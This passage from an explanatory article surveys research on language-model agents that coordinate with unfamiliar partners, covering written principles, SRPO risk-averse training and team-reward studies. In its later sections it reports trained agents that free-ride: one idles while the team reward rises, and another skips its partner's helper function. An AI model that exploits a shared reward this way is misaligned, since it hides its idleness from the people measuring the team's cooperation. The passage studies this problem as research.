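| Ad Hoc Conventions | 4%, 95.8 | 0%, 50.0 | 16%, 82.7 | 0%, 50.0 |
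| Permuted signals | 8%, 82.0 | 4%, 49.6 | 14%, 77.0 | 2%, 49.9 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23%, 7.38 | 5%, 8.22 | 10%, 8.92 | 18%, 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21%, 7.80 | 3%, 7.78 | 20%, 7.88 | 13%, 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14%, -149.7 | 30%, -15.9 | 10%, -13.0 | 10%, -13.7 |
| Matrix Game | 34%, 0.62 | 3%, 0.97 | 22%, 0.78 | 16%, 0.84 |

Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. These include Ad Hoc Conventions and its variant with permuted signals, even though average scores in both fell by a third or more. A score of 49.5 or less counts as a failure in these games, and the cautious plan of always showing the answer earns 50. The agents could instead have spent a round or two finding a shared code and then used it, as they often did without the text.

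Brittle Bridge shows the opposite problem with failure rates. Grok 4.1 Fast failed about twice as often with the text, yet its average loss shrank to roughly a tenth of what it was without the text. A bridge collapse deducts 1,000 points, so one collapse in the 50 games would have lowered the average by 20. The average with the text was -15.9, so the bridge never collapsed. The agents failed by waiting too long for each other to go first.

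In Cat and Dog, the text also worked when the partners were different models. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 earned exactly 5 in every pairing. Worked examples of good play from three other games were less dependable. With them in the prompts, pairs of different models averaged about 4.8, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged -1 when Grok went first. In the reduced version of Hanabi, the text didn't raise scores.

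Code agents, which write a whole program in advance, benefited much less from the text. Scores for programs from different models rose from -0.51 to 4.46 in Cat and Dog but fell from 9.53 to 7.10 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. Without the text, the programs had relied on an alphabetical code in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, which is arbitrary by the text's standard but very reliable. With the text, some programs switched to the safe plan while others kept signalling, and the mixture scored below the 8 that the safe plan guarantees. Hayler and colleagues attribute the weak effect to programs that tried to follow the text but overlooked unusual situations. The text may also have added little because the code agents' ordinary prompt already included a warning about incompatible conventions.

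### Discovering the text automatically

Since the hand-written text doesn't suit every game, Hayler and colleagues also used an automated search to find a better one. The search starts with five candidate texts. At each of 20 steps, GPT-5.4 edits a candidate, for example by adding, removing or rewording a point. Grok 4.1 Fast then writes programs to play two games, Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and a critic (another language-model call) revises any program that doesn't follow the candidate text. The search then pairs these programs with each other in cross-play and discards a candidate if another does at least as well in both games and better in one.

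The winning text is about a third as long as the hand-written one. It favours actions that would "still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations" and discourages those that work only if the partner guesses one particular reason for them. This principle seems better because it depends on how likely a misunderstanding is, not on whether another convention could exist. For example, it might allow the alphabet in Tiny Hanabi Fixed if an agent expects nearly everyone to use it.

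Grok 4.1 Fast did better as a text agent with the discovered text than with the hand-written one, although the search had used only code agents. Programs written by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro improved modestly when paired with programs by other models, but not when paired with other programs by the same model. The search used only two games, so it's hard to know how general the text is.

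### Whether rivals would adopt one text

Hayler and colleagues assume that developers can agree on a text, and they compare only pairs in which both players have it or neither does. In Cat and Dog, an agreement is only partly necessary. If Alice alone follows the text, she removes the barrier and the pair earns 5, as long as Bob can recognise a cat. If Bob alone follows it, he bails out when he sees the light and they earn 0.5. A developer can therefore protect its own agent when that agent moves first, but depends on the other developer when it moves second.

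A company whose agents mostly meet their own copies has a reason to refuse. When everyone had the text, Gemini 3 Pro's programs averaged 5 with each other and 4.72 with other models' programs, compared with 10 and -1.63 without it. If a fraction $f$ of their partners are other Gemini programs, they do better without the text when

$$10f - 1.63(1-f) > 5f + 4.72(1-f)$$

which means that $f$ is above 56%. The company could avoid this loss by applying the text only to outside partners, but then its agents would need a dependable way to recognise each other.

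Rival companies might also adopt the same text but have models that interpret it differently. Under the hand-written text, the agent has to judge whether a convention is "arbitrary or essential", and two models may disagree about that just as they disagreed about which light signal was natural. A company also can't see its rival's prompt, so it would have to test the other agent to find out whether it follows the text. The practical obstacles are still smaller than for a shared training method, since a paragraph of text is easy to publish and try.

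### Training a model on its own rules

Developers can combine the two routes by training a model to follow written principles. Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026) did this in *LLawCo* with pairs of agents that carry out household tasks in simulated homes. A language model reads records of failed attempts and summarises what went wrong in up to five "laws", such as "Plan Before Acting". It then selects successful attempts that followed these laws and rewrites the reasoning behind each action to cite one of the laws. The researchers train the model on these rewritten attempts.

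With Qwen3-14B, the full method succeeded in 74% of tasks. Putting the laws in the prompt without the extra training gave 69%, and training without any laws gave 67%. Three complete runs of the method ranged from 72% to 74%, so these gaps are probably real. But with Gemma-3-12B, laws in the prompt alone did as well as laws plus training, at 61%. Training Qwen3-14B on general laws written by people worked nearly as well as the full method, at 73%.

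The laws affected what the agents chose to do. In one test, the trained agent messaged its partner 92% of the time with the law "Begin with a Plan", but only 19% of the time when the researchers replaced that law with "Prioritize Immediate Action".

However, Zhou and colleagues did not test their agents with held-out partners. Both agents in a pair ran the same model, and each model produced its own laws from its own failures. Qwen3-14B's laws were mostly about planning and communication, while Gemma-3-12B's included standing close enough to an object before picking it up. Two companies that used this method separately could produce agents that follow different laws.

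### How training produces free-riding

Written principles address misunderstandings, but an agent may also have learned to leave the work to its partner. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces some failures with new partners to this habit.

They illustrate it with a game in which two players each decide whether to work. If at least one works, both receive 1, but a player who works loses 0.4. If the partner works with probability $q$, an agent gets 0.6 for certain by working and $q$ on average by idling, so it should idle when $q$ is above 0.6. The game has two lopsided solutions, each with one worker and one free-rider. Separate training runs can settle on different solutions, just as they settle on different levers, and if two free-riders are then paired, neither works.

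*Strategic risk aversion* makes an agent plan for a partner that is somewhat worse than the one it knows. An imagined adversary may change the partner's behaviour to hurt the agent, but pays more the further it departs from what the partner really does. If the agent's strategy is $x$ and the partner's is $y$, the agent maximises

$$U^{\tau}(x, y) = \min_{p}\left[U(x, p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p, y)\right]$$

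where $U(x,p)$ is the agent's ordinary expected payoff when the partner follows $p$, and KL measures how far $p$ departs from $y$. The setting $\tau$ controls the price. Near zero, the adversary can afford almost no change, and the agent cares only about its average payoff. A larger $\tau$ makes changes cheaper and the agent more cautious.

In the work game, let $x$ be the probability that the agent works. Solving for the adversary's best choice gives the probability of the partner working that the agent should plan for:

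$$p = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,e^{\tau(1-x)}}$$

The adversary multiplies the odds that the partner idles by $e^{\tau(1-x)}$. This factor is largest for an agent that never works ($x=0$), because that agent loses the most if its partner stops. An agent that always works ($x=1$) loses nothing if its partner stops, so the factor is 1.

Qu and colleagues add a small entropy bonus with weight 0.2, so that neither player's choice is completely predictable. They show the outcome as a graph, but it can also be calculated from the formulas. With $\tau = 0$, one player works about 88% of the time and the other about 20%. With $\tau = 2$, the adversary multiplies the odds against the free-rider by 5, so the free-rider has to plan as though its partner worked only 60% of the time, the point where idling stops being better. Both players adjust, and the only remaining solution is for each to work about 65%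 of the time.

| | Task done with training partner | Task done with a player from another run |
|---|---|---|
| No risk aversion | 91% | 79% |
| $\tau = 2$ | 88% | 88% |

Caution makes the original pair slightly less successful, since the players sometimes both work or both idle, but they no longer depend on who takes which role. In other games, caution can help even the original pair. In another of the paper's examples, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalised for its own effort. Moderate risk aversion raises the average distance they push it from two thirds of the way to four fifths, and both are better off.

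The entropy bonus is essential in the work game. If the partner were certain to work, the adversary would incur an infinite penalty for making it idle even occasionally, and the free-rider could go on idling. The method therefore exaggerates a partner's existing lapses but can't add behaviour the partner never shows.

For the same reason, it shouldn't be expected to prevent arbitrary codes. Suppose that in training Bob reads Alice's light signal correctly as often as he names an animal he can see. The adversary can then do equal damage to both plans, signalling and removing the barrier. Removing the barrier takes 5 points off the score, so signalling always stays 5 points ahead and Alice keeps using her private code.

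### From the formula to language models

Qu and colleagues turned the objective into a training algorithm called SRPO (Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization). Each agent practises with an adversary, a second neural network that gets more reward when the agent gets less but is penalized for departing from the real partner's current policy. For the same amount of practice, training with SRPO took about as long as with the standard method, in which the agents learn side by side.

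The first test was a small kitchen where every move reduced the mover's score by 0.2 points. The standard method always produced one agent that carried onions and one that avoided moving. Agents trained with SRPO shared the work and scored about as well with partners from other runs as with their own. Changing the entropy bonus alone didn't achieve this, although high-entropy training works very well in Hanabi. In a game of tag, SRPO agents did slightly worse than standard agents with their training partners but better with new partners.

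In the language-model experiment, two models debated school mathematics problems. They first answered separately, then saw each other's reasoning and revised their answers in two more rounds. The researchers trained four small models: Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They then paired models of different sizes and counted a problem as solved only if both gave the right answer.

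SRPO did better than the standard method in all six pairings. For Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-4B, joint accuracy rose from 0.711 to 0.848. The other five gains were much smaller, between 0.017 and 0.043, and the published results have no margins of error.

This study did use a partner from outside training, an unmodified Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct from another company. With that partner, SRPO raised the trained model's own accuracy from 0.587 to 0.671 for Qwen3-0.6B, but only from 0.901 to 0.917 for Qwen3-4B. The test was narrow, with one weak outside partner and one kind of problem, and all these models are tiny by current standards.

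The debate results also can't show whether free-riding disappeared. After SRPO training, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-4B were both right on 87% of problems, but Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on only 41% when it debated with Llama. It may have learned mainly to adopt a better partner's answer. That is a sensible way to get the right answer, but joint accuracy gives both models equal credit even when one copied the other.

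### When a rising reward hides an idle partner

Mao and Perrault (2026) report a clear case of this problem in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*. They trained teams of small language models on a shared reward, giving each agent its own adjustable weights. An ordinary program listed the possible actions at each moment, such as putting an onion in a pot, and carried out the one the model chose. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where either cook can make soup alone, pairs of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 agents went from no deliveries to about six per game.

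In the pair the researchers examined, one agent did nearly all the cooking while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. They never handed each other anything, even though the result looks like successful teamwork. Both agents could deliver soup when they were alone in the kitchen, so inability doesn't explain the waiting.

Unlike in the work game, these agents faced no penalty for effort. The idling probably occurred because the training method gave both agents the same credit for the team's result. If one agent delivered more soups than usual while the other stood still, the training also reinforced standing still.

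Running each agent alone is a simple way to check whether a team reward reflects cooperation. In Forced Coordination, trained pairs delivered 7.57 soups on average and each agent delivered none by itself, so they must have cooperated. Team reward can also understate an improvement. In a game where seven agents pick apples from patches that die if stripped bare, training raised the harvest from 77 to 98 apples. More importantly, about 2.5 of the six patches survived to the end, whereas the untrained agents had destroyed them all by the middle of the game.

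Mao and Perrault did not test their agents with held-out partners, but the roles the agents learned suggest that new partners would cause problems. In a game where apples grow only if someone cleans the river, three of the seven agents learned to clean, three learned to eat, and one barely moved. A team of seven eaters, each from a different run, would presumably get no apples because no one would clean the river.

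A coding experiment had a similar result. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B agents to write short programs together. One agent writes a helper function, and the other writes a main function that is supposed to use it. Pairs trained with a standard reward had a pass rate of 71.3%, but the main function made valid use of the helper only 37.9% of the time. The second agent often seems to have solved the problem by itself.

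Liu and colleagues proposed training the agents on comparisons between pairs of solutions instead of a fixed score. One version raised use of the helper slightly, to 40.2%, but lowered the pass rate to 61.0%. So using a partner's work more often isn't automatically better. A good teammate should leave out a partner's function that is wrong or unnecessary. Their main experiments paired each agent only with the partner it had trained with, so they don't show whether it could use a stranger's function.

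### Whether varied partners are affordable

Fictitious co-play trains an Overcooked agent with many different partners so that it can work with strangers. Qu and colleagues argue that this approach quickly becomes impractical for language models. Fictitious co-play needed 32 training runs just to produce its pool of partners. Mao and Perrault found that training even one team multiplied the compute needed by the number of agents, which limited them to models with two to four billion parameters.

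But this objection applies mainly to training a new pool. Language-model developers already have a pool in the separately trained models that many companies offer. Running these models as practice partners takes much less computing power than training them. The agent practises with one partner at a time, so each game takes about as much computing power with a pool of ten partners as with a single partner of similar size, although the agent gets less practice with each partner.

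Since unskilled partners were useful in fictitious co-play, a developer could include old or small language models, which are cheap to run, in the training pool. The developer could also add partners that ignore requests or break promises, and keep a few companies' models out of training for the final test. None of the four studies that trained language models tried such a pool. It might still be less varied than expected from the number of companies, because models trained on similar text can share habits.
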